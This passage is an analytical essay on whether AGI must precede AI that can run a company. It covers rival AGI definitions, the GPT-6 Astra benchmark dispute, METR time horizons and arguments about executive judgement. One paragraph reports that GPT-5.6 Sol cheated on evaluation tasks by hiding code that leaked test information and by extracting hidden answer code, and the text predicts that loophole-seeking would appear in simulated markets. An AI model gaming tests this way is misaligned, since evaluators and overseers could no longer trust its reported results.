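Some of these abilities clearly matter to an executive. On-the-spot reasoning includes planning and theory of mind, and memory storage includes recalling particular events and their context. But a score of 100 describes a highly proficient educated adult, and most such adults could not immediately take over running a manufacturer. Hendrycks and colleagues say that they measure cognitive abilities, not specialised economic know-how, and that the score does not directly predict automation. So under this definition, AGI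 could arrive before AI that can run a company.

Another gap is initiative, since a manager who acts only when asked would be of little use to the furniture company. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a framework for judging claims about AGI, points out that the psychometric definition excludes autonomous agency and does not specify whether a system may wait for prompts.

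AI could also become able to run a company before it reaches AGI. The tests for AGI award points for keeping a musical beat and for drawing circles quickly with a mouse, and a chief executive needs neither skill. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that several important kinds of AI could arrive before or after AGI. One of their examples is an AI that can operate indefinitely, acquire resources and defend its own existence. They do not list an AI manager, but the same reasoning applies to it.

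The zero for long-term memory storage looks like a serious obstacle to both AGI and management. Developers work around it by giving models very long working memories or letting them search documents. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that long working memories fail on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. If they are right, a system that relies on long working memory could not run a company. However, companies already keep accounts, contracts and minutes, which human executives also depend on. If good records can largely replace memory, a system that scores well below 100 might be able to run a firm.

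### Definitions by the ability to learn

François Chollet, an AI researcher, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill at a task is weak evidence of intelligence, because a developer can produce skill with enough training data or built-in rules. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills, given what it knew at the start, how much experience it had and how far the new tasks differed from the old ones. Chess programs do badly by this measure even when they play well.

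ARC Prize, a non-profit that Chollet co-founded, runs a series of tests based on this idea. It defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Humans learn to run companies, so an AGI in this sense could too, but it would already be an AGI before it had learned. At human efficiency, the learning could take a long time, since most people who run large companies first spend decades in other jobs.

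An AGI might shorten this apprenticeship by studying the records of thousands of firms or by running many copies of itself in different companies. How much that would help depends on how well lessons from one firm apply to another. Bandiera and her colleagues found that firms need different kinds of chief executive, which suggests the lessons apply imperfectly.

An AI that learns poorly might still run a company before AGI exists. A developer could train a system on so much business data that it ran a firm in a steady industry well, even though it needed far more examples than a person to learn anything new. By Chollet's measure, it would not be very intelligent. Whether it could cope depends on how often companies face truly new situations, so this definition doesn't settle whether AGI would have to come first.

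### Ladders of levels

Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed in *Levels of AGI* (2023) that researchers ask how far a system has progressed toward AGI instead of whether it is one. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces their scale, which runs from level 0, no AI, to level 5, a superhuman system that outperforms every human. Between those levels, an "emerging" system is comparable to an unskilled person, and a "competent" one performs at least as well as the median skilled adult. An "expert" system reaches the 90th percentile of skilled adults, and a "virtuoso" one reaches the 99th. Narrow and general systems are rated separately, so the chess computer Deep Blue counts as a virtuoso narrow system.

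On this scale, whether AGI comes before AI that can run a company depends on the level of AGI. Morris and colleagues classed ChatGPT as an emerging AGI in 2023, when it could not run a company, so emerging AGI came first. A competent AGI has to reach the median across a wide range of non-physical tasks. If those tasks include running a company, it must do so roughly as well as the median chief executive, so AI could not reach this level before it could manage a company capably. But a wide range of tasks may leave out running a company, as may "most" economically valuable work in OpenAI's charter. Google DeepMind's later framework, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), adds a list of the human cognitive abilities that an AGI should match, which brings it closer to the approach of Hendrycks and colleagues.

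Bloomberg reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had described five levels of AI to its staff: chatbots, reasoners, agents, innovators and organisations. The fifth level means AI that can do the work of a whole organisation. Anyone who accepts this order and places AGI at the fourth level or below must conclude that AGI comes before AI that can do an organisation's work. If AGI is the fifth level, the two arrive together.

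The ladder is not evidence for either order, because OpenAI simply put organisations last. A system might run a chain of launderettes competently without inventing anything, and so manage an organisation before it qualified as an innovator. The top level also requires more than management, because an AI that does all of an organisation's work must do the staff's jobs as well as the chief executive's. An AI that manages human employees could therefore appear long before AI reaches the fifth level.

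### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

These differences mattered when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Greg Brockman told reporters that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but he left users to decide whether Astra met the definition (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). He also predicted that people looking back in a couple of years would date AGI to about that time, and perhaps to Astra (Live Science, *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*).

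OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, described the model as state of the art in fields including software engineering, science and professional work, and claimed that it scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. ARC-AGI-3 is ARC Prize's test of learning in unfamiliar surroundings. It consists of small turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to explore to work out the goal and the rules, and plan a way to win. The score depends partly on how many actions the player needs, compared with people who tried the same games. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had scored only 0.43%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*.

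ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results from two harnesses, where a harness is the software that controls a model's tools and what it remembers. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra carried forward only the notes it chose to keep, and its best score was 62.7%. The Provider Adapter harness also preserved the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compressed long conversations. Astra scored 99.9% in this harness, and 96.7% even with the reasoning setting at "none".

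Many news reports compared the 99.9% with 7.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that Sol's figure came from the Standard harness, so the fair comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%, which is still a very large gain in one generation.

It is less clear which result better reflects Astra's ability. Human players remember what they were thinking a moment ago, so a harness that discards the model's reasoning arguably handicaps it. OpenAI had already made a similar argument about Sol in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). But a harness can also add ability of its own. Strands Agents, which makes software for building agents, claims that its harness raised the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 to 99.95%, compared with an official 30.16%. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able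 to solve the games in the Standard harness. But when the question is whether an AI could run a company, the model and harness should be judged together, because a firm would use the best harness it could get.

ARC Prize called the results a major milestone and reported that in the Provider Adapter harness Astra used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels. But it stated that it was "not claiming that it is AGI", because the games have fixed rules and closed-ended goals and do not represent the complexity of the real world. A market differs in these respects, since competitors respond and there is no defined point at which a company has won. Astra's results running a simulated company, which a later section covers, are more direct evidence of whether it can run a company.

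Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of claims for language models, made a similar objection on the day of the launch. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026), he called the model impressive but denied that success on ARC-AGI proved AGI. He suspected that it would do best where a computer can check the answer and would have a lot of trouble with open-ended real-world tasks. If he is right, the model would disappoint at work such as company strategy. He described his view as very tentative, and he had not had early access to the model.

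On 6 September, after the launch, Huang announced that AGI had arrived. Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026) reported Marcus's reply that Huang had given no evidence or definition, and that Astra met only one or two points of a ten-point definition. *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, from the research and advisory firm Forrester, accused Marcus of moving the goalposts and said several of the ten points looked more like superintelligence. Those points came from a bet, not from *A Definition of AGI*, which Marcus co-authored. The criticism of Marcus is reasonable, but it doesn't show that Astra matches a well-educated adult in all ten domains of *A Definition of AGI*. The computer scientist Toby Walsh told Information Age that ARC-AGI-3 measures one specific part of AGI and that there may never be a single test for the whole.

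Other measurements support his view. The Next Web reported that the evaluation firm Artificial Analysis initially gave Astra the same overall score as its predecessor. Astra had improved on long pieces of knowledge work but had got worse on a benchmark that weights tasks by economic value. How much closer OpenAI had come to AGI would therefore depend on whether AGI is defined by learning or by jobs.

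Brockman and Marcus could agree on everything Astra can do and still draw opposite conclusions about management. If Astra failed at running a company, Brockman would have to give up the inclusion claim, and if it succeeded, Marcus would have to give up the hardness claim. Neither result would count against someone who used the other man's definition.

### Whether AGI has a date

Some people would reject the question of whether AGI must come before an AI that can run a company. AI ability is very uneven, or "jagged". A model may prove a new theorem and then fail at something a child can do. Because different weaknesses disappear at different times, there may be no single moment at which AI becomes general, and so no way to say whether capable management came before or after it. AI ability was already uneven in December 2024, when OpenAI announced its o3 model. Chollet called o3 a big milestone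 on the way to AGI but added that it still failed a fair number of simple tasks (Fortune, 2024).

Brockman has accepted that AI's abilities are uneven but still treats AGI as something that can be dated. In R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*, which appeared before Astra's release, he expected that AGI would still be jagged but would have a floor, so that it could do almost any intellectual task a person does on a computer. AGI would then arrive on the date a system reached that floor. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) defines this kind of threshold precisely. It groups tests into families, such as reasoning, memory and social interaction, takes a system's worst result in each family, and assigns a level only if all of those results clear a set bar. A strong result in mathematics therefore cannot make up for a poor one in memory.

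Suppose a definition of AGI lists several abilities and sets a bar for each. If later systems keep the abilities of earlier ones, AI reaches AGI when it clears the last of these bars. Likewise, AI can manage a company once it clears the last bar that management requires. If the definition includes every ability that management needs and sets its bars at least as high, AI can manage a company by the time it reaches AGI. If the definition omits an ability that management needs, such as acting without a prompt, either could come first. Astra's weaker result on economically valuable tasks suggests that later systems do not always keep earlier abilities, so a single system has to clear all the bars at once.

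An average makes a poor threshold for AGI. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) notes that Hendrycks and colleagues take the arithmetic mean of their domain scores, which lets strengths offset weaknesses. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, asks whether a system that retains nothing between sessions can be generally intelligent, however well it scores elsewhere. Hendrycks and colleagues give a similar warning about a system that scores 90 overall but has no long-term memory storage. Their own definition of AGI avoids the problem because it requires a score of 100, which a system can reach only with full marks in every domain. A threshold of 90 would still let strengths offset weaknesses.

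The reply gives AGI a date, but the date depends on the threshold chosen. If the threshold is 90% on ARC-AGI-3, Astra passes in one harness and fails in the other, so the threshold has to specify the test conditions as well as the score. The choice hardly matters if people's thresholds put AGI only a few months apart. Brockman was relaxed about whether AGI was "this model, the last one, or the next one", and it would take years to find out whether any of those models can set a company's direction. But Marcus's ten points could put the date much later than Brockman's. If a capable AI manager appeared between the two dates, it would come after AGI by Brockman's definition and before AGI by Marcus's.

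## The argument that executive judgement needs general intelligence

No reduction shows that running a company takes general intelligence, so people who believe the hardness claim have to argue for it from the nature of the work. Their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The most valuable part of an executive's job is work that nobody can list in advance.
2. Developers cannot train a narrow system to succeed at this work, because the results are few, arrive late and have many causes.
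3. Employees, customers and rivals respond to what the executive does, so a fixed policy stops working.
4. Decisions about people, products and money affect one another, so a firm cannot hand them to separate tools.
5. Therefore, any system that can run a company has a general ability to learn new kinds of work.

This is an argument by elimination. A developer who wanted a narrow manager could program it with a list of tasks, train it on business results, give it a fixed policy or assemble it from separate tools. Each of the four premises rules out one of these methods, and the conclusion follows only if no other method would work. The premises do not rule out one obvious alternative, which is to copy the decisions of human executives.

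### Work that nobody can list

Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of future AI, has defended the first premise with the example of Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon. He was answering a reader who saw a job as a bundle of tasks and thought firms would automate each task only when a machine could do it more cheaply than a person. Byrnes thinks this view leaves out what made Bezos valuable.

When Bezos started Amazon in 1994, nobody gave him a specification of what to do in every situation. Amazon later built a huge business renting out computing power over the internet. Nobody knew how to run such a business in 1994, because Bezos and his employees had not yet invented the modern idea of one. Byrnes argues that nobody knows what an "AGI Jeff Bezos" would be doing on a random day in the future. It would be working on a task nobody can imagine today, with methods that do not exist yet.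 It would judge its progress by intuitions about that particular business that a person would need years of experience to acquire. The task would serve a plan that not even the system has thought of yet, in a world that may have changed radically.

So Byrnes says that a developer who automated every task Bezos has ever done would not even have begun to automate Bezos, because his main value was his ability to work out how to do things nobody had done before. To show that a machine could have this ability, Byrnes points to the human brain. Its design has barely changed since our ancestors lived on the African savannah, yet people with such brains built the global economy and learned new occupations without needing a new brain design for each one.

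The argument depends on how the developer automated the old tasks. A system that can run a cloud computing business today may have learned how from the many people who have done it since the business was invented. A system that could have invented the business using only what people knew at the time would already have the ability Byrnes is describing. His conclusion holds for a system that learned from existing examples, which is the kind a developer would get by working through a list of tasks.

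However, most executives never invent an industry. The head of a furniture company with 300 employees mostly deals with problems that other firms have had before, such as a late supplier or a quarrel between two departments. Byrnes's example is about one of the most successful founders in history. He sets a similar standard for AGI itself. In a short FAQ called *Artificial General Intelligence*, he imagines giving an AI seed capital and asking it to found a company, which it does as skilfully as the most competent human chief executive who works only remotely.

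The LessWrong essay *if your agi definition excludes most humans it sucks* objects to standards of this kind. It agrees with Byrnes that general intelligence is about working out what you don't yet know how to do, but objects that he demands this ability at the level of a human genius. Almost everyone can solve some unfamiliar problems without being able to found Amazon. One commenter replied that most humans can't do any of the interesting things that humanity does, so a definition that includes most humans misses what matters about AGI.

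Most of the new problems an ordinary executive faces are new only to the firm. If the furniture company's sawmill goes bankrupt, its head may never have dealt with that before, but thousands of other managers have, and a system trained on their experience could handle it. Problems that are new to everyone are rarer, but ordinary firms do face them. In the spring of 2020, their managers had to decide how to keep a workshop open during a pandemic, with rules that changed every few weeks and little recent precedent.

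The first premise therefore applies to ordinary firms only as often as such problems occur. Suppose that one year in ten brings a problem so unfamiliar that a narrow system would ruin the firm. The chance of five years without one is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, and the chance of twenty years without one is about 12%. A narrow system could easily get through a five-year trial and look like a competent manager. Human executives also ruin firms in bad years, so the system might even do as well as the median executive.

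The ability to handle new problems may also come in degrees. A commenter on Byrnes's FAQ doubted that a sharp break separates today's AI from the kind Byrnes describes, and expected steady improvements in memory, reasoning and independence to lead from one to the other. If so, firms could use systems that cope with mildly unfamiliar problems long before any system could found a company like Amazon.

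### Too few results to learn from

Developers train many of today's AI systems by reinforcement learning. The system attempts a task many times, each attempt receives a score, and training makes the actions that led to high scores more likely. This has worked very well for programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, notes that the method is harder to use where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm.

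A company's results are slow and noisy. Suppose a developer wants to know which of two strategies leads to higher sales. The better one adds 7%, about the gap that Bandiera and her colleagues found between chief executives one standard deviation apart in style. Other factors make firms' sales vary with a standard deviation of 20%. If n firms follow each strategy, the standard error of the difference is 20 × √(2/n) percentage points. For a gap of 7 points to be twice the standard error, n has to be at least 8 × (20/7)², which rounds up to 66. The developer would need 132 firms and might have to wait three years for the effect to appear. That would settle one comparison, while reinforcement learning typically needs scores for many thousands of attempts.

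Another of Byrnes's readers suggested a way to get more training data from each company. A developer could record every thought, word, email and action of a successful founder over several years, and reward the system whenever a funding round closed or a new hire did well. The reader granted that this would not be enough data on its own. Byrnes replied that nobody could make such a record anyway, because founders have too many thoughts and most of them are not in English. The reader agreed that it was impractical, and thought the main alternative, letting the system practise in a simulator, was impractical too. An accurate simulator would have to include the start-up's employees, customers and competitors, and events in the rest of the world.

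A simulator would also have to be free of loopholes. METR (2026), a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on software tasks more often than any public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. In one case, the model's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the tests it had to pass. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. Those tasks had clear rules, but a simulated market would offer many more ways to score well without managing well, and a system trained in it for long enough would probably find some.

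METR has also tested models on work that has no automatic score, where their judgement lags behind their programming but is improving. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers judged the designs. According to Newsroom America, the researchers considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But on evaluation design, METR rated the newest models, such as Anthropic's Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier had been clearly below it.

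OpenAI's records of how agents perform in its own research fit the second premise less well. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* reports that between August and October 2026 the agents succeeded at an estimated 69% of communication tasks, 58% of analytical tasks, 43% of tasks that involved building research infrastructure, and 25% of tasks involving software that runs finished models. A computer can check software more easily than a message to a colleague, so if automatic checking were all that mattered, the agents should have done better on software than on communication. The communication tasks may have been easier, though. OpenAI also found that the agents still struggle with research judgement and with planning experiments, which supports the premise.

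Developers may not need to train a system on companies, because ability gained on easier tasks with plenty of quick feedback might carry over to management. Byrnes's reader also raised this possibility. Bezos is an example, since he founded Amazon without first practising on thousands of similar companies.

Whether this objection concedes the need for general intelligence depends on how much the training tasks differ from the real work. A system that has practised thousands of negotiations with simulated suppliers may do well with a real supplier, and nobody would call it generally intelligent for that. But if training on mathematics and computer code left a system able to settle a strike, it would have the general ability to learn that the conclusion describes, at least within business. An objector who relies on transfer between such different tasks has therefore accepted the conclusion.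 The alternative is to train the system on tasks that resemble everything important a manager will meet, but then the objector has to reject the claim that the important work is impossible to list.

Copying human executives avoids the shortage of results in a different way. The developer needs a record of what executives decided, but does not need to know which decisions worked. Language models have been trained on many accounts of business decisions, and a system that always did what a typical executive would do might well match the median, mistakes included. The method is limited because written records leave out most of the reasoning, as Byrnes pointed out about founders, and because a copy has nothing to follow when the situation is unlike any in the records. Even so, the possibility of copying is the most serious gap in the argument when the standard is the median executive.

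Human executives also have few results to learn from. If they still become good at the job, they must be relying on what they learned elsewhere, which suggests that a general ability to learn is valuable in the job. If they do not, much of the difference between their results is luck, and a narrow system could match the median executive without much skill.

### People and rivals who respond

A furniture company that cuts its prices at the end of every quarter will sell more benches at first. After a year or so, retailers learn the pattern and hold back their orders until the discount. Staff adapt as well. If the company pays them a bonus for each finished bench, they will finish more benches and check fewer joints. A developer who fits a policy to last year's data is using a record of how people behaved before they had responded to that policy.

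The natural remedy is to refit the policy often. Suppose a policy's benefit halves every h months as other people adjust to it, and refitting the policy every m months restores the full benefit. The average share of the benefit that the company keeps is then (1 − 2^(−m/h)) / ((m/h) × ln 2). For a pricing rule that loses half its benefit in six months and is refitted every three, the share is 85%. For a strategy that rivals copy just as fast, but that the company can refit only every three years because the results take that long to appear, the share is 24%. If the strategy's benefit took six years to halve, the share would again be 85%. Refitting therefore works when the company learns faster than other people adapt, which is common in pricing but probably less common in strategy.

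Refitting is also limited because it changes only the numbers in a model, and someone has to choose what the model includes. If a rival starts renting out garden furniture by the season, a model of prices and discounts cannot represent the rental business, however quickly or often the company refits it. Someone has to notice the change and work out what it means for a firm that only sells furniture.

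A program can beat opponents who respond to its moves without having general intelligence. Chess and poker programs have beaten the best human players, who adapt to every move, yet these programs can do nothing else. They succeed because the rules never change and they can play millions of practice games. A program running a company would have neither advantage, because rivals can make moves that nobody has listed and the program cannot replay a year. The third premise therefore reinforces the first two but adds little support of its own.

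### Decisions that affect one another

Suppose the furniture company is considering a more expensive bench. To make it well, the company would have to retrain its joiners and borrow money for better timber. Launching the bench without the other two changes would lose $40,000 a year. Retraining alone would cost $20,000 and borrowing alone would cost $10,000 in interest, but all three together would earn $90,000. If separate tools for products, people and money each evaluated one change while holding the others fixed, each would correctly reject that change, and the company would miss the best choice.

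Comparing every combination of decisions soon becomes impossible, because three yes-or-no decisions have eight combinations and twenty have more than a million. One way to deal with this is to hold meetings across several functions, which distinguished the "leaders" in Bandiera and her colleagues' study.

But companies already divide these decisions among departments, and most survive. The finance department sets a budget, and the others work within it for most of the year. If each department could estimate how each of the eight combinations would affect its own costs and sales, a simple program could add up the figures and choose the best one. One of Byrnes's readers expects software to coordinate better than human managers, because departments with conflicting incentives distort what they report.

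Departments still send some conflicts upwards, such as when the budget cannot cover both the retraining and a new machine. More importantly, the simple program can only compare combinations that someone has proposed. The plan for the bench is on no department's list, because it makes sense only to someone thinking about the timber, the joiners and the customers together. The fourth premise shows that separate tools need a coordinator, but not that the coordinator needs general intelligence, unless thinking of the combinations is itself work that nobody can list in advance.

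### Time horizons

Executives answer for results over years, and many people doubt that current AI can stay on course for that long. The best-known evidence comes from METR's time horizons, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR estimates how long a skilled person takes to do each of a large set of tasks, has AI agents attempt each task several times, and fits a curve to the results. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which the curve predicts that it will succeed half the time.

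The curve is a logistic function with two parameters. If t is the length of the task and h is the 50% horizon, the predicted chance of success is 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β), where β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The curve also determines the 80% horizon, which is h / 4^(1/β). If a model has a 50% horizon of 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 4 hours, the curve therefore puts its 20% horizon at 64 hours, however it performed on tasks of that length. In a January note on the limits of the method, METR (2026) pointed out the strange consequence that better performance on the hardest tasks can lower a model's 80% horizon.

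Time horizons have grown very fast. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* reports a horizon of about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 and finds that horizons have doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR (2026) introduced a larger set of tasks and put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. In May it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours and an 80% horizon of about 4 hours.

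These figures are less exact than they look. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its tasks at the time, so the figure for Mythos Preview shows little more than that the model's horizon was too long for the test to measure. The result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR detected and handled the model's cheating. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people, which widened the confidence intervals by 14%. A systematic error in those times as large as the differences between the people METR timed would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon of 16 hours could be anything from 7 to 37. The doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

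Another weakness is that a handful of tasks may decide a result. *How to game the METR plot* counts only 14 tasks in the range of lengths that mattered most for the models it discusses, so one or two extra successes would noticeably raise a model's horizon. Most of those tasks were in cybersecurity and machine learning, which AI companies train their models to do. METR's November 2026 update added much longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some abilities were still growing exponentially.

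Someone could extend the trend to tasks as long as an executive's. If a 16-hour horizon doubled every four months, it would pass 2,000 hours, roughly a working year, in 28 months. It would reach three working years about six months later. Opponents of the hardness claim might take this as a forecast of when AI could manage a company, and supporters might reply that the current horizon is still far too short.

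The measure supports neither of them well. A time horizon describes the difficulty of a task, not how long an agent can work on its own. METR compares its human times to those of a new employee or freelance contractor who knows little about the project, whereas an executive's decisions depend heavily on knowing the firm. METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they have clear instructions and automatic scoring. Most jobs involve other people and can't be scored this way. METR gives these as reasons why an 8-hour horizon does not mean AI can automate all jobs. It also found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result than when an automatic test scored it.

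An AI model's ability in one field is a poor guide to its ability in another. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other kinds of task, including self-driving and using a computer's screen and mouse, though with less reliable data. Horizons grew exponentially in the other fields as well, but their lengths differed greatly. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. A model with a 16-hour horizon in software might therefore have a horizon of a few minutes, or several weeks, in some part of management.

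It is also unclear whether running a company is one long task or many short ones. METR does not count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because many people could share them. A long task must be work that cannot be divided, such as finding the faults in a complex system when each repair reveals another. Half of the activities that Mintzberg recorded lasted less than nine minutes. An AI with a short time horizon could manage a company by doing such activities one after another if they are independent, but a year of management is a single long task if decisions affect one another, as the fourth premise claims. Measuring an AI's time horizon cannot show which is true, because that depends on how companies work.

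Reliability matters as well. If a year of management consisted of 50 separate weekly tasks, a system with an 80% chance of success at each would have about a 1 in 70,000 chance of getting all 50 right. All executives make mistakes, and most can be corrected the following week. But a firm may not recover from a disastrous acquisition, so for some decisions it would want a success rate closer to 99%. METR does not report a 99% horizon, because measuring one accurately would take many more tasks, and very short ones.

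Results from inside AI companies show that tests can overstate how well agents do real work. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026) used data that OpenAI and Google had published about agents working on the companies' internal tasks. Agents succeeded 80% of the time on tasks about nine minutes long at Google and 16 minutes long at OpenAI, after Naam raised OpenAI's figure to allow for faulty tasks and tools. Estimates based on METR's measure were 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. Some of that gap comes from how people measure the tasks, since an expert who knows the work may be up to ten times faster than the people METR timed. That would still leave a gap of at least three or four times, and the internal tasks are much closer to METR's tests than company strategy is.

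Agents seem to do better on longer tasks at OpenAI. TechRadar reports that in October 2026 they completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those lasting four to eight hours, up from 13%. So agents can finish many tasks that take hours but still fail too many that take minutes. A manager with this record would sometimes do impressive work, but someone else would have to check the rest, which is part of the manager's job.

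### What the premises establish

If the premises are true, they support the hardness claim most strongly when management must meet the highest standard. A founder who creates a new kind of business does work that cannot appear in a list, in training data or in the records of other executives. The same is probably true of the world-class chief executive in Korinek's claim, who has to beat rivals that can buy the same narrow system.

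The premises prove much less for the median chief executive of an established firm. A system that copied experienced managers and updated its prices often might do about as well as they do until it met a problem new to everyone. The hardness claim would then be true only if such problems occur often enough to make a narrow system fail during the test period, and the premises don't establish how often they occur.

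The conclusion also applies to only one kind of AGI, a system with a general ability to learn new kinds of work. This is close to Chollet's idea of intelligence but weaker than ARC Prize's definition, since a manager doesn't have to learn skills unrelated to the job, such as playing the violin. The premises don't show that a capable manager would meet the definitions of Hendrycks and colleagues or of OpenAI's charter, so AI that can run a company could still arrive before AGI under those definitions.

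The hardness claim is easier to defend under more modest definitions of AGI. The essayist who criticised Byrnes's standard uses "weak AGI" for a system that reasons at a human level but may lack long-term memory or perception, and "baby AGI" for one that can solve new problems within the human range, even if less well than the average person. Any system that could handle a company's unlisted work would almost certainly qualify as a baby AGI. The essayist thinks baby AGI already exists, so anyone who accepts this definition and believes AI cannot yet run a company must conclude that AGI came first.

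Byrnes's own standard for AGI makes the hardness claim harder to defend for people who run companies but don't found them. A system might run the furniture company as well as its present head and still be unable to found a company as well as the best human chief executive. It would not be an AGI by that standard, so it would refute the hardness claim for ordinary management. Byrnes's argument about Bezos still supports the claim for founders.

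## The argument that narrower tools are enough

Nobody has shown a narrow system that runs a company well by the standard set out earlier, so people who reject the hardness claim have to argue indirectly. Some divide the executive's job into parts that separate tools could do. Others point out that simple statistical rules often beat experts, or argue that a machine could make up for weaker judgement with consistency and volume. Still others note that narrow programs have already mastered tasks that once seemed to need general intelligence.

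### Dividing the job among tools

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, describes in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) how limited systems could add up to something very capable. He imagines a future of "comprehensive AI services", where each service is a system that performs a bounded task, such as translating a document or checking a design. Developers keep adding services until the services cover nearly everything people want done, including developing new services.

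Drexler's example closest to running a company is medical research. Besides the laboratory work, someone has to compare rival proposals, divide the money among them and manage the projects. He thinks developers could automate the "technical and managerial tasks" one at a time, and he finds it hard to imagine them training a single generic system to do all of cancer research. He also argues that a set of separate systems is no more complicated than one agent with the same skills, because the agent has to do the same kinds of work internally, where nobody can see it.

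Owen Cotton-Barratt and Lizka Vaintrob describe one way companies might reach this point, in a short history written as if from 2041. They do not offer it as a forecast. In the late 2020s, workers consult AI more and more, and firms start recording exactly what they want from each task. Managers then rearrange the work into forms that software handles well. The first companies without human workers appear in 2032, mostly as gimmicks, but automated management spreads quickly after that, and many firms that are slow to adopt it go out of business. By the mid-2030s, specialised systems advise on which parts of the work to automate next. Most of the automation relies on specialised systems that run briefly and stop. By 2041, AI essentially runs most new companies, although nearly every country still requires human directors.

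In their story, firms change to suit the tools. Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, makes a similar point about manufacturing. A carpenter with power tools still does a carpenter's job, but when engineers design a process around what a machine can do, as with plywood, it may no longer resemble the human work it replaced. In the same way, the furniture company might stop negotiating with each retailer and publish one price list with fixed discounts. A simple program could then handle sales that used to need a skilled negotiator. Comparing a machine with today's chief executive may therefore overstate what the machine has to do. But a firm can redesign only its own work, and its rivals and customers have no reason to become easier for software to handle.

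Emmett Shear applied the idea to chief executives in November 2023, shortly before he briefly became interim head of OpenAI. He was responding to an article about replacing expensive chief executives with automation, according to *Emmett Shear, OpenAI's 3rd chief executive in 3 days* (Williams, 2023). He considered four parts of the job ready for automation: communication, detecting problems and opportunities, identifying talent, and giving constructive feedback. These overlap with several of Mintzberg's ten managerial roles, including the monitor, the spokesman and the leader, and they probably take up much of the time executives spend in meetings.

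### One decision in separate hands

Suppose the furniture company is considering whether to sell in Germany. A monitoring tool detects a rise in German imports of wooden garden furniture. A forecasting tool estimates sales, a pricing tool proposes prices, and a legal tool lists the safety and packaging rules. A finance tool then combines their figures. If the company opens its own sales office, it spends $600,000 upfront and earns $250,000 a year for four years. At a discount rate of 10%, those earnings are worth about $792,000 today, so the plan is worth about $192,000. If the company sells through a German distributor, it spends $100,000 upfront and earns $80,000 a year over the same period, so that plan is worth about $154,000.

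The office is worth more if the forecasts are right, but the company would lose six times as much if nobody bought anything. Drexler thinks AI advisers should present a choice like this as a menu of good options with different costs, benefits and risks, and let people choose. He expects competition to push decisions that depend on speed, such as trading shares, towards direct machine control. But he expects senior executives to keep authority over strategy, because strategic decisions can usually wait and a system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options. This may be a good arrangement, but a person would still choose the strategy, which is the part of the job in dispute.

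The owners could do without that person by stating their preferences in advance. If they set the tools to reject any plan that risked more than $300,000, the tools would choose the distributor. Boards already set similar limits for human executives. So the need for someone to choose the goal is a fairly small obstacle, at least when the owners know what they want.

Joining the parts is harder. The sales forecast may assume that German manufacturers would keep their prices, while the pricing tool assumes that they would match any cut. Each assumption is reasonable, but a figure that depends on both is meaningless. Engineers can prevent this mistake by giving the tools a shared list of assumptions. But suppose the retailer that buys a third of the company's benches also owns shops in Germany and would treat a sales office there as competition. The evidence is in the sales director's letters,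 but none of the tools was set up to look for it.

C. West Churchman (1963), a pioneer of operations research, noted that economists had imagined a decision-maker who acts on "given" information, much as a program acts on its inputs. He objected that it is not clear what "given" means for real managers. An executive has to decide what to look at before deciding what to do. This problem does not arise for the finance tool in the German example.

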